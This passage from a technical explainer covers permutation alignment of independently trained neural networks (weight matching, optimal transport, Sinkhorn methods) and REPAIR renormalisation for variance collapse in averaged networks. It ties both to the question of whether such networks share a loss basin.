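The first term compares the neurons' incoming weights and the second compares their outgoing weights. The algorithm, a form of coordinate descent, has four steps:

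1. Start with every $P_\ell$ equal to the identity, so that B keeps its own order.
2. Go through the hidden layers in random order.
3. At each layer, compute $C_\ell$ from the current permutations of the neighbouring layers, solve the assignment problem and update $P_\ell$.
4. Repeat from step 2 until a full pass changes nothing.

The procedure must stop, since every change raises the dot product and there are finitely many reorderings, but it can stop before reaching the highest possible dot product. One example has two ReLU networks, A and B, each with one input, two hidden layers of two neurons, one output and no offsets. Network A has first-layer weights $(1,2)$, the identity matrix between the hidden layers and output weights $(1,2)$. Network B has $(2,1)$, the identity and $(2,1)$. Both compute $5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and swapping the neurons in both of B's hidden layers turns it into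 A exactly.

The dot product is 10 with no swaps, 9 with a swap in either layer alone, and 12 with both. The algorithm starts with no swaps and changes one layer at a time, so it stays at 10. The midpoint network computes $4.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so a barrier remains between two copies of the same network. Activation matching finds the correct permutation here because it doesn't depend on the order of neurons in the neighbouring layer.

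### Residual connections

Layers that feed the same shortcut must share an order, and the algebra of one residual block shows which reorderings remain free. If $x$ is the list of channels that enters the block, the block computes $y = x + W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$. Suppose we shuffle the channels of $x$ with $P$ and the block's inner neurons with $Q$. Then

$$Px + (PW_2Q^\top)\,\sigma\big((QW_1P^\top)Px\big) = Py$$

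Each block's output has the same permutation $P$ as its input, so all blocks in a chain share one $P$, while $Q$ can be chosen separately for each block. The chain ends where the shortcut has its own weights, since these can be permuted to match a change of order.

Weight matching finds the shared $P$ by adding up the similarity matrices of all the layers that read from or write to the shortcut, then solving one assignment problem for the sum. Each channel's partner must therefore suit every block at once. Ainsworth and colleagues report that their methods fail on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that has even fewer permutation symmetries because it uses many channel-by-channel convolutions.

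### Learning the order from the midpoint's loss

Activation and weight matching both rely on a substitute for the barrier. The third method from Ainsworth and colleagues works on the midpoint network's loss directly. The obstacle is that an order can't change gradually, so there is no slope to follow. They get around this with a straight-through estimator, a trick for training through a step that has no useful gradient. It keeps a free set of weights $\tilde\theta$, which can change gradually, and uses it to steer the choice of order:

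1. Start with $\tilde\theta$ equal to A's weights.
2. Use the weight matching algorithm to find the reordering of B closest to $\tilde\theta$.
3. Average this reordered B with A, and compute the midpoint's loss on a batch of training data.
4. Compute the gradient as if step 2 had returned $\tilde\theta$ unchanged, and use it to update $\tilde\theta$.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The midpoint always uses a true reordering of B, so the loss in step 3 is accurate even though the gradient in step 4 is only a rough approximation. Training starts from the reordering that weight matching would give and tries to improve on it. This method gave slightly lower barriers than the other two, but it takes far more compute because every training step includes a full matching.

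### Soft matching

A permutation pairs each neuron with exactly one neuron in the other network. But a feature that takes up one neuron in A may be spread over two in B, and the two layers may have different numbers of neurons. Singh and Jaggi (2019), in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, handled such cases with a *transport map*, a matrix whose entries give the share of each neuron in one network that is assigned to each neuron in the other. Optimal transport finds the map that assigns every neuron in full while minimising the total dissimilarity between matched neurons, weighted by the shares assigned.

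Their method goes through the network once, from input to output. At each layer, it applies the previous layer's map to the incoming weights, compares the neurons by weights or activations, and solves for the new map. A regularisation parameter controls how widely the shares may spread. According to *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (2023), lower values give harder matchings, and at the extreme the matching is a permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues note that the activation version reduces to their own activation matching when the regularisation is zero and all neurons count equally.

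The survey *Deep Model Merging* (2024) contrasts this method's single pass with the repeated passes of other methods. A single pass saves time, but the weight version of the method compares only neurons' incoming weights. Suppose two first-layer neurons have nearly identical incoming weights, but the rest of network A uses only the first and the rest of B uses only the second. The incoming weights don't show that the neurons need swapping, and without the swap the midpoint network gives about half the correct output. Ainsworth and colleagues built a small example of this kind, in which weight matching makes the swap because it also compares outgoing weights.

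They also ran both methods on the same pair of ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet. The midpoint network was 1.38% accurate with optimal transport and 51.01% accurate with weight matching. When they restricted weight matching to one pass, accuracy reached only about 7%, so most of the difference probably came from the repeated passes. The gap was small for VGG11 networks on CIFAR-10, at 85.98% against 86.57%.

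The proof that reordering neurons leaves a network's function unchanged applies only to true permutations, and a soft map that blends two neurons will generally change what the network computes. A smooth connection between A and a soft-aligned B is therefore not evidence that A and the original B share a basin, because the soft-aligned B is a different network. This may be fine for someone who only wants a good merged network.

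Guerrero Peña, Dubail and colleagues (2022), in *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation*, use soft matchings only to search for a permutation. They replace each permutation with a matrix of adjustable numbers $X$ and apply the Sinkhorn operator, which exponentiates every entry of $X/\tau$, then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1. As the temperature $\tau$ falls, the result approaches a permutation. For the 3-by-3 table above, the entries for the three best pairs are between 0.87 and 0.89 at $\tau = 0.1$ and about 0.98 at $\tau = 0.05$.

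This operator is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the permutations of all the layers at once, for any differentiable objective. Guerrero Peña and colleagues give three such objectives: the distance between the weights, the loss at the midpoint of the line between them, and the loss at a random point on that line, redrawn at each step. They added the third because minimising the loss at the midpoint alone can leave high loss elsewhere on the line.

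### The Git Re-Basin results

Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different starting weights with different batch orders, matched them and measured the loss along the line between them. The outcome depended heavily on width:

| Network | Data | Width | Normalisation | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, three hidden layers | MNIST | 512 neurons | none | zero |
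| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | standard | layer | remains |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 16 to 32 times standard | layer | falls to zero |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | standard | layer | remains |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | standard | batch | 67% lower |

All three methods reached a loss barrier of zero on MNIST, though activation matching did slightly worse than the others. The ResNet20 and VGG-16 networks used layer normalisation instead of the usual batch normalisation. Batch normalisation fails in an averaged network unless its statistics are recomputed, as was done for ResNet50.

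On MNIST, the test loss after weight matching was lower between the two networks than at either network. A zero barrier doesn't require this dip, but one would expect it if both networks lay on the slopes of a single basin.

The ImageNet result is a large improvement, but a third of the barrier remains, so the networks don't share a basin. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that wider networks would remove the remaining barrier, as they did on CIFAR-10, but they didn't test this on ImageNet. For thin networks, they say that either the search missed a good reordering or some other symmetry is involved. They also list failures that width alone doesn't explain. VGG networks trained on MNIST didn't align, and neither did MNIST MLPs trained by SGD with too low a learning rate or by the optimiser Adam with too high a one.

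### Cost, data and reliability

On one GPU, weight matching took 3 seconds for the MNIST network, 33 seconds for ResNet50 and 194 seconds for a ResNet20 of 32 times the standard width. Ainsworth and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude faster than activation matching. It also needs no data, so it can be used when the training data are private. Activation matching needs inputs but no labels, and the straight-through estimator needs both because it computes a loss.

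Searching with relaxed permutations is usually slow. One such method, OT4P, runs gradient descent over orthogonal matrices, which include permutation matrices as special cases. In *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026) found that OT4P took about 40 minutes on VGG11, whose widest layers have 4,096 neurons. Ten weight matching runs with different layer orders took under three minutes in total.

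Weight matching works well on wide, fully trained networks but is less dependable on others. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* compared it with activation matching on VGG-16 networks with layer normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10. Weight matching failed to align networks trained for fewer than about 80 epochs, and sparse networks from which repeated pruning had removed most of the weights. Activation matching was usually more robust, but it was not better in every case.

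The likely reason is that weight matching relies on large weights, which appear late in training. Deleting the smallest weights before matching hardly changed the result, while deleting the same number at random made it worse. The researchers also found that layers close to the input could be matched earlier in training than deeper layers, which fits the common observation that early layers settle first.

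Weight matching can also fail when the two networks have the same starting weights. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) made small changes to one of two identical networks at the start of training, and weight matching after training didn't lower the barriers between them. For two transformers (an image model and the language model BERT), it returned the original order unchanged. The experiment can't distinguish between two explanations: neuron order may not have caused these barriers, or each neuron may have stayed close enough to its original counterpart to make the original order a local optimum, as in the two-neuron example above.

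### What a failed search shows

A successful search is strong evidence however it was done, because we can check that the reordering leaves B's outputs unchanged and measure the loss along the line. A failed search is much weaker evidence. The algorithm may not have found the best reordering by its own measure, as in the two-neuron example. Even if it did, that measure is how close the weights are, and the reordering with the closest weights may not have the lowest barrier.

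A plausible measure for choosing a reordering can be misleading. Ainsworth and colleagues tried picking the reordering of B towards which the loss falls fastest, starting from A. The loss fell at first but then rose to a high barrier.

In some cases the search also failed even though a good reordering existed. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* took the reordering that aligned two VGG-16 networks at the end of training and applied it to saved copies from earlier in the same two runs. This lowered the error barrier from about 70 percentage points to between 3 and 8 at every stage, including the early epochs where weight matching had failed. Similarly, for the sparse networks, a reordering found before pruning gave lower barriers than one found by matching the pruned networks.

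The researchers therefore don't treat a failed search as evidence for or against a good reordering. Failure would be evidence against one if the method nearly always succeeded when a good reordering existed, but no one has shown that any of these methods is that reliable on independently trained networks. The usual test is to shuffle a network's neurons and see whether the method can undo the shuffle, which is much too easy.

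Horioka and colleagues showed this with neural radiance fields (NeRFs), small networks that store a three-dimensional scene and render it from any angle. Weight matching undid every shuffle, for NeRFs as well as for an MLP, VGG11 and ResNet18. They then trained pairs of NeRFs on the same scene from different starting weights and measured the quality of the midpoint network's images by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where higher is better. The midpoint scored 6.2 with no matching and 11.1 with weight matching. Activation matching reached 16.2 on the same networks, so weight matching had missed a better reordering. OT4P had put about 99% of the shuffled neurons back in place at its better settings, but on the independently trained networks it did no better than no matching.

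### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Horioka and colleagues think that weight matching goes wrong by committing to a definite order too early, so that an error in one layer spreads to its neighbours. Their own method works from input to output and commits gradually. At each layer, it solves the assignment problem for $C_\ell$ to get a provisional permutation $\hat P$, then uses $\hat P^\top C_\ell$ to build a soft version of it. It raises the singular values of this matrix (its stretching factors along different directions) to the power $\tau$, and blends the result with the identity matrix:

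$$P_\ell = \hat P\Big[\tau\,(\hat P^\top C_\ell)^{\langle\tau\rangle} + (1-\tau)I\Big]$$

Here $\langle\tau\rangle$ denotes the change to the singular values. At $\tau = 1$, the layer passes on all the similarities in $C_\ell$, including those of the runner-up pairs. At $\tau = 0$, only $\hat P$ is left. The method uses $\tau = 1$, $0.5$ and $0$ in turn, then finishes with ordinary weight matching.

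Horioka and colleagues report a midpoint score of 14.4 decibels in 6 seconds, the best result among the methods that compare only weights, though still below activation matching. The evidence is fairly thin, with one pair of seeds for each of eight scenes. The schedule also matters a lot, as two values of $\tau$ gave 12.9 decibels and five gave 13.5. They compared the schedules on the same scenes they used for the main result.

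Bürgin and colleagues note a shift towards training a separate network to predict the alignment, instead of solving a new optimisation problem for every pair of networks. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, uses optimisation but aligns whole collections of networks together.

Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, depart furthest from the earlier methods because they don't look for similar neurons at all. They look for an order in which the two networks don't interfere with each other. To see what this means, take one layer of the midpoint network, with $a_A$ and $a_B$ as the activations from the layer before. If that layer carries the average of the two sets of activations, the next layer receives

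$$\frac{W_A+W_B}{2}\cdot\frac{a_A+a_B}{2} = \frac14\big(W_Aa_A + W_Ba_B + W_Aa_B + W_Ba_A\big)$$

The first two terms are what each network would compute on its own. The last two are interference, in which one network's weights act on the other's activations. Similarity-based matching makes the interference harmless by making the networks alike, so that $W_Aa_B$ is close to $W_Aa_A$. Ito and colleagues instead try to make both interference terms zero, so that the midpoint network can run the two computations side by side.

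They measure the interference at each layer by the average squared size of these two terms. This quantity depends quadratically on how B's neurons are reordered, so matching each layer is a separate quadratic assignment problem. They solve it approximately with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly finds the best permutation according to the current gradient and moves part of the way towards it. One version uses the activations from 1% of the training images, without labels, and another uses only the weights.

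The table gives their test accuracies in per cent, averaged over three pairs of networks. The last column is for the version that uses activations. The convolutional networks had batch normalisation, with statistics recomputed after averaging.

| Network and data | Endpoints | Midpoint, no matching | Midpoint, weight matching | Midpoint, least interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 512 neurons, MNIST | 97.6 | 93.4 | 97.6 | 97.1 |
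| MLP, 512 neurons, Fashion-MNIST | 87.9 | 72.5 | 82.9 | 85.1 |
| VGG-11, standard width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-20, 16 times, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| VGG-11, double width, CIFAR-100 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-20, 32 times, CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 73.2 |

For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 at standard width, weight matching leaves the midpoint about 6 points below its endpoints, while the new method loses nothing. So weight matching's failure on these thin networks didn't mean that every reordering was bad. Its success on wide ResNets in 2022 also depended on more than width, since in the same table it still loses over 6 points on CIFAR-10 at 16 times the standard width. Unlike the 2022 networks, these had batch rather than layer normalisation and six times the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and either difference could be responsible.

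Reordering may be unnecessary if the networks are wide enough. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that the barrier was almost zero at large widths whether or not the researchers applied weight matching first. Ito and colleagues give the required widths as 8,192 neurons per hidden layer for MLPs and 16 times the standard width for VGG-11. Their own method aims to get the same effect in smaller networks.

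A midpoint network without interference gives the same answers as an ensemble of its two endpoints, even if the endpoints have learned quite different things, so a low barrier does not show that they have learned the same things. Ito and colleagues tested this with ResNet-20 networks that had each learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They added the reordered weights instead of averaging them, and the result scored 83.3% on the combined test, compared with 79.5% for the ensemble. Weight matching did worse than no matching, presumably because two networks trained on different classes have few similar neurons to pair.

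But these midpoints don't quite meet the definition of a zero barrier. The factor of ¼ in the equation above should be ½ for a true average, and the shortfall doubles with each additional layer. The midpoint's outputs are therefore too small, which doesn't change the predicted labels but makes the probabilities far too close to uniform. Ito and colleagues multiply the outputs by a constant fitted on held-out data, and they report low loss along the line only after this correction.

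## Why averaged networks fail, and how renormalisation repairs them

Ito and colleagues had to scale up their midpoint's outputs because the signal shrank at every layer. Midpoints made by ordinary matching have a milder form of this problem. Their activations vary less across inputs at each successive layer, and the last layers of a deep network can respond almost identically to every image. *REPAIR* calls this variance collapse and corrects it by rescaling and shifting the midpoint's activations so that their mean and spread match those of the endpoints.

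The researchers measured the collapse by adding up the variance of every neuron in a layer over a batch of training data, then dividing this sum by the average of the same sums for the two endpoint networks. A ratio of 1 means no variance was lost. In the midpoint of two aligned 35-layer MLPs trained on MNIST, the ratio was almost zero by the last layer. It fell more than tenfold for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet50 on ImageNet. Skipping the alignment seemed to make the collapse worse.

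### The variance of an averaged neuron

Take one neuron in the first hidden layer, and call the sum it computes before the nonlinear function its *pre-activation*. Both endpoints, A and B, receive the same input $x$, so the midpoint's pre-activation is exactly the average of theirs:

$$X_{\text{mid}} = \frac{w_A+w_B}{2}\cdot x + \frac{b_A+b_B}{2} = \frac{X_A+X_B}{2}$$

Over many inputs, $X_A$ and $X_B$ have standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ and a correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

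$$\mathrm{Var}(X_{\text{mid}}) = \frac{s_A^2+s_B^2+2\rho\,s_As_B}{4}$$

and if both neurons have the same spread $s$, this simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_{\text{mid}}) = \frac{1+\rho}{2}\,s^2$$

Averaging two neurons does not reduce the variation in their activations if their correlation $\rho$ is 1. With a lower correlation, one neuron is often above its mean when the other is below, so their deviations partly cancel.

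*REPAIR* gives 0.4 as a typical correlation for aligned neurons. The midpoint neuron then has 0.7 times the original variance and $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84$ times the original standard deviation, so multiplying its activations by about 1.2 would restore the original variance. Individual pairs can be far from this correlation. When the researchers aligned two ResNet50 networks, some first-layer filters looked almost identical to their partners, while others had no close match.

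At a point on the line between the endpoints where A has weight $\alpha$, the variance is $1-2\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-\rho)$ times the original. With $\rho = 0.4$, the variance is 11% lower than the original a tenth of the way along the line and 30% lower at the midpoint, where the reduction is largest.

If every layer kept 0.7 of its variance, ten layers would keep $0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$. With uncorrelated neurons, roughly what we'd expect without alignment, they would keep $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$. These figures are only illustrative, because the derivation is exact only for the first layer. In later layers, the endpoints receive different inputs, and the midpoint applies averaged weights to activations that have already shrunk. The measured variance does fall with depth, which probably explains much of the rapid rise in barriers that Entezari and colleagues saw when they made their networks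 deeper.

### Two ways to restore the spread

Both versions of the correction have the same target. For each neuron or convolutional channel that we choose to correct, the interpolated network should have

$$\mathbb{E}[X_\alpha] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[X_A] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[X_B]$$

$$\mathrm{std}(X_\alpha) = \alpha\,\mathrm{std}(X_A) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{std}(X_B)$$

The target standard deviation is the average of the two neurons' standard deviations, which is larger than the standard deviation of their averaged activations unless the neurons are perfectly correlated.

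The closed-form version never runs the interpolated network:

1. Run both endpoints on the same training data. For every hidden neuron, record the variance in A, the variance in B and the covariance between the two.
2. Choose a position $\alpha$ on the line and compute the neuron's rescaling factor:

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha\,s_A+(1-\alpha)\,s_B}{\sqrt{\alpha^2s_A^2+(1-\alpha)^2s_B^2+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_A,X_B)}}$$

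3. Stretch the neuron's pre-activations around their mean by $\beta$.

The denominator equals the interpolated neuron's spread in the first layer, so $\beta$ is exact there. For example, spreads of 1 and 3 with a correlation of 0.4 give the midpoint a spread of about 1.76. The target is 2, so $\beta$ is about 1.14. The recorded statistics work for every $\alpha$, so correcting many points on the line takes little compute. In deeper layers $\beta$ is only an approximation. It was good enough for deep MLPs, but it didn't significantly lower the barrier for ResNet50 on ImageNet.

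The second version measures the interpolated network itself, and is the one that the name REPAIR normally refers to:

1. Run about 5,000 training examples through A and B, and record the mean and standard deviation of each selected channel.
2. Average the weights, then add a batch normalisation layer after every module to be corrected. Set its scale to the target standard deviation and its shift to the target mean.
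3. Run about 5,000 training examples through this network with the added layers in training mode. Each added layer standardises its input to mean 0 and spread 1, applies the target scale and shift, and records the mean and variance that it saw. Any batch normalisation layers that the network already had stay frozen.
4. Switch the added layers to evaluation mode, so that they use the recorded statistics and become a fixed rescaling and shift.
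5. Fold them into the weights. If a channel had mean $m$ and spread $s$, and the targets are $\mu$ and $\tau$, then

$$w \to \frac{\tau}{s}\,w, \qquad b \to \frac{\tau}{s}(b-m)+\mu$$

The folded network has the same architecture and size as the endpoints. The procedure uses no labels or gradients. It is more accurate in deep networks because it measures each layer's statistics after correcting the earlier layers.

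Unlike the ReLU rescaling symmetry, this correction leaves the outgoing weights unchanged, so it changes the network's function, as intended.

If the networks already have batch normalisation after every convolution, we can repair their midpoint more simply, by running data through it and storing new means and variances for each channel. Batch normalisation layers store these values during training and use them afterwards. When we average two networks, we also average their stored values, which describe the endpoints and overstate the midpoint's spread. The layers therefore divide by too large a number and leave the signal too small. Storing new values removes this error. *REPAIR* notes that this reset is mathematically equivalent to correcting the outputs of all the convolutions. Researchers had used it on averaged networks since 2018, but apparently not on averages of independently trained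 ones. In residual networks, unlike the reset, the full correction also covers the output of every residual block.

### How much of the barrier disappears

The table gives the test accuracy of midpoint networks in per cent. *REPAIR* aligned every pair by matching neurons with correlated activations.

| Network | Data | Normalisation | Aligned only | Aligned and renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
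| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | batch | 66.0 | 94.1 |
| ResNet20, 8 times standard width | CIFAR-10 | batch | 32.3 | 94.4 |
| ResNet20, 8 times standard width | CIFAR-10 | layer | 90.3 | 93.2 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | batch | under 1 | 41.1 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | batch | under 1 | 56.5 |
| ResNet50, double width | ImageNet | batch | under 1 | 64.2 |

The ResNet18 endpoints score 95.5% on CIFAR-10, so the correction narrows the midpoint's gap to them from almost 30 points to about 1.5. It does this without training or reordering the neurons, so the midpoint already had most of the features it needed, but at the wrong scale.

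The results on ImageNet are much weaker. The barrier for ResNet50 falls by 74%, from 76 percentage points of error to 20, but a network 20 points worse than its endpoints isn't in the same basin as them by any usual standard. Doubling the width lowers the remaining barrier to 12.9 points. The researchers suggest that harder datasets need wider networks, since their widest CIFAR-10 network had a barrier of nearly zero with a last layer about as wide as the standard ResNet50's.

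Ainsworth and colleagues reached their earlier 51% on ImageNet after recomputing the batch normalisation statistics, which the *REPAIR* researchers had suggested to them after the first version of their paper. Given the under-1% scores, their midpoint would probably have been close to useless without this reset. *REPAIR* reached 53.2% by correcting only the convolutions, which amounts to the same reset. Correcting the residual blocks as well added another 3.3 points.

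Depth matters much less after renormalisation. With the closed-form version, midpoints between MNIST MLPs stayed above 90% accuracy for networks of up to 27 layers, compared with up to six layers without correction. For VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the barrier grew as depth increased from 11 to 19 layers, but after renormalisation it was small and roughly constant. The correction also helped residual networks trained without normalisation. At 16 times the standard width, the loss barrier between ResNet20 networks dropped below 0.05 with either batch or layer normalisation.

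The researchers also renormalised the averages of *unaligned* ResNet18, VGG11 and ResNet50 networks to test whether renormalisation could connect any two networks, even if their neurons don't correspond. Accuracy improved near the endpoints, but a good midpoint needed both alignment and renormalisation.

The first-layer calculation helps to explain why. For neurons with equal spread, the correlation between the midpoint's pre-activation and either endpoint's is

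$$\mathrm{corr}(X_{\text{mid}},X_A) = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0.84 for $\rho = 0.4$ and 0.71 for $\rho = 0$. Rescaling and shifting a variable don't change its correlation with anything. Renormalisation can therefore make the signal larger, but it can't remove what an unrelated neuron has mixed into it. Only a better match can do that.

### Layer normalisation and two conflicting results

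Before *REPAIR*, two results seemed to contradict each other. The optimal transport method in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* left a barrier of 16 points between two ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10. The two networks were 93.1% and 93.2% accurate, their matched average 77.0% and their plain average 18.5%. Ainsworth and colleagues reached a barrier of zero between ResNets on the same dataset. One of the methods they tested, activation matching, is a special case of optimal transport, so optimal transport should do at least as well as activation matching.

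*REPAIR* attributes the difference to Ainsworth and colleagues' use of layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. During testing, batch normalisation only applies a fixed rescaling and shift, so variance lost in one layer carries over to the next. Layer normalisation recomputes its statistics for each input, so it scales up a signal that is too small before passing it on, and the losses can't build up in the same way.

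The table above supports this explanation. At 8 times the standard width and with the same matching method, the uncorrected midpoint scores 90.3% with layer normalisation but only 32.3% with batch normalisation. This evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't rerun the optimal transport method on networks with layer normalisation, but the 58-point gap is more than large enough to account for a 16-point barrier.

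Layer normalisation only partly explains the zero barrier, since Ainsworth and colleagues also needed very wide networks. *REPAIR* used its own matching method and got barriers similar to theirs at up to 8 times the standard width, but a higher barrier at 32 times.

Layer normalisation only partly replaces the correction. It standardises each input's activations across the neurons of a layer, rather than each neuron's activations across inputs, so a neuron that has become nearly constant can stay that way. This may be why renormalisation still improves the midpoint from 90.3% to 93.2%. The endpoints also tend to be worse than with batch normalisation. At standard width, ResNet20 reached 92.4% with layer normalisation and 93.6% with batch normalisation.

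### When the offsets drown out the input

Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Vanishing Feature*, looked at what remains when the variance collapses. Take a network with two layers and no nonlinear function:

$$f(x) = W_2(W_1x+b_1)+b_2 = W_2W_1x + (W_2b_1+b_2)$$

Only the first term depends on the input, so all the variance comes from it. Suppose averaging shrinks every weight matrix by a factor $\lambda < 1$. The input term shrinks by $\lambda^2$, or by $\lambda^L$ in a network with $L$ layers. An offset added at layer $j$ passes through only $L-j$ later matrices, so averaging shrinks it less, and the last offset passes through none. In a deep enough midpoint network, the offsets become much larger than the input term.

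They observed this in 8-layer linear networks trained on MNIST. The part of the activations that depends on the input faded towards zero, while the constant part grew and overtook it in the last layers. For networks with nonlinear layers, they defined the constant part as the activation for an all-zero input and found the same pattern. On this account, alignment helps because matched weights cancel less when averaged, and residual connections help because they carry early signals past the layers that would weaken them.

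REPAIR could then swamp a signal that is still weak after rescaling, because it adds back a constant when it sets each channel's mean to the average of the endpoint means. Qu and Horvath tried two alternatives. One rescales the activations without shifting them. The other reduces the offsets more in deeper layers, multiplying those of layer $\ell$ by $\alpha^\ell$ and $(1-\alpha)^\ell$ instead of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$.

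The comparison used pairs of VGG16 networks without normalisation layers, trained on CIFAR-10 and aligned by activation matching. The endpoints averaged 91.9% and 91.7% accuracy. In the last column, only the last 6 of the 14 layers are merged, and both endpoints' versions of the first 8 run side by side.

| Correction | Midpoint, all layers merged | First 8 layers kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 91.2 |
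| REPAIR | 39.1 | 87.4 |
| Rescaling only | 84.7 | 92.4 |
| Reduced offsets | 82.9 | 91.8 |

On these networks REPAIR does worse than no correction, and dropping the shift more than doubles its accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the small barriers that *REPAIR* reports for VGG networks of similar depth. The discrepancy may come from training, since the earlier networks were trained with five times the weight decay, but neither study tests this directly. Qu and Horvath found that REPAIR remained the most effective correction for networks with residual connections and for ImageNet, so their alternatives don't replace it in general.

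The result also weakens any conclusion drawn from a failed midpoint. A slightly different correction brings the same averaged VGG16 weights to within about 7 points of the endpoints, although the networks would have seemed incompatible even after renormalisation if only REPAIR had been tried. The 92.4% in the last column is higher than both endpoints, but it is weak evidence about basins, because that network contains the early layers of both endpoint networks and has 20% more weights than either.

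### More networks and later corrections

The loss of variance is greater when we average more than two networks. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) derives the variance of an average of $n$ equally correlated quantities, each with variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\Big)$$

*Why Do More Experts Fail?* applies this to weights, but the algebra is the same for first-layer pre-activations, and setting $n = 2$ gives $(1+\rho)/2$ again. With $\rho = 0.4$, averaging five networks preserves 0.52 of the variance, and averaging a very large number preserves 0.4. The rescaling factor rises from 1.2 for two networks to about 1.4 for five, but never exceeds 1.6.

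Crisostomi therefore still renormalises the activations after averaging several aligned networks. In *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Gervais and colleagues (2023) extended REPAIR to any number of networks and used it during training. Two variants of their method replace the networks' weights with averages every few epochs, and renormalising after each replacement gave a small but consistent gain. One would expect the gain to be small if the repeated averaging keeps the networks similar, since highly correlated neurons lose little variance when averaged.

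The closed-form version's weakness is that it takes its statistics from the endpoints. *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) describes the same problem in methods that merge networks trained for different tasks. These methods choose a layer's merged weights using the inputs that the layer received in the original networks, but merging the earlier layers changes those inputs. The paper calls this change merging covariate shift, and measures it by modelling a layer's inputs before and after merging as two normal distributions.

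*CrossMean* (2026) makes a similar criticism of these methods. It measures how closely the inputs a layer receives in the merged network match those it receives in each original network. It also discusses correcting layers in order of depth. The forward-pass version of REPAIR already has this advantage, since each added layer receives the output of the corrected layers before it. The newer methods use such statistics to choose the merged weights, whereas REPAIR only rescales weights produced by plain averaging.

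Resetting batch normalisation statistics has become routine. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), which generates the weights of new networks instead of training them, recomputes these statistics for each generated network and cites variance collapse as a reason. When aligning networks, it also reorders the stored statistics along with the channels. Otherwise, each channel would use another channel's mean and variance, and the reordered network would no longer compute the same function.

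### Whether the repaired path still lies in one basin

Renormalisation complicates the straight-line test for a shared basin. It changes the interpolated networks but not the endpoints, A and B, because each endpoint already has the target statistics. Once we fold the correction into the weights, the path still runs from A to B but leaves the straight line in between. *REPAIR* acknowledges that this goes beyond "strictly permuted linear interpolation".

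The bend in the path is easiest to see in the first layer. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a neuron's spread is proportional to the length of its weight vector, and the correlation between two neurons is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The average of two vectors of equal length but different direction is shorter than either, and renormalisation stretches it back to their length, so the weights follow an arc instead of a straight line. Ainsworth and colleagues tried interpolating the whole weight vector along such an arc, and found it slightly better in some cases but not by enough to switch from straight lines. Most of their networks had layer normalisation, which largely cancels changes in a layer's overall scale, so those networks had little to gain from the arc.

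The repaired path is much stronger evidence that two networks are compatible than a curve trained to have low loss. Such curves connect nearly any two trained networks without alignment, so the conjecture would be trivial if a curved path were enough to establish a shared basin. REPAIR chooses only a scale and a shift for each channel, without using the loss, and it fails on unaligned networks.

The claim that two networks share a basin is easier to defend when they use batch normalisation. The means and variances that each network stores are measured from its activations on data, not trained by gradient descent. We can therefore define the loss at a point in weight space as the loss after measuring these statistics afresh. This hardly changes the loss at the endpoints, whose stored statistics are already about right, and the loss depends only on the trained weights and the data. With this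 definition, the path between A and B is again a straight line in weight space. If the loss along it is low, the two networks share a basin in the ordinary sense.

The full correction doesn't fit this defence, because its targets come from A and B. The loss at a point in weight space would then depend on which pair of networks we were interpolating between, so there is no single loss surface that could contain a basin. This problem affects every network without normalisation layers, and the extra correction to residual blocks. For such networks, it's more accurate to say that the endpoints can be connected after a correction than that they share a basin.

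Averaging can distort activations even within one basin, so needing a correction isn't a sign of separate basins either. In *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024) aligned and merged networks with different pretraining, and found that the merged activations were further from the originals at each deeper layer. Rescaling and shifting the activations for each task improved the results considerably. But the same correction also improved merges of networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model, and Sharma and colleagues place those networks in a single basin.

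The wide ResNets with layer normalisation remain the cleanest evidence for the conjecture, because they have zero barrier along the original straight line without any correction. With batch normalisation, the case for one basin on CIFAR-10 is nearly as strong if we treat the stored statistics as measurements of the network's activations, not as parameters.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, claims more broadly that many failures of linear mode connectivity come from "correctable statistical artifacts" rather than from a basic incompatibility between solutions. This fits the CIFAR-10 results well but is too optimistic about ImageNet, where the ResNet50 midpoint is still 20 points worse than its endpoints even though renormalisation gives every corrected channel the intended mean and spread. Either the matching missed a better order of the neurons, or the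 two networks differ in ways that neither reordering nor rescaling can remove.

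## From pairs to many networks: is there one shared basin?

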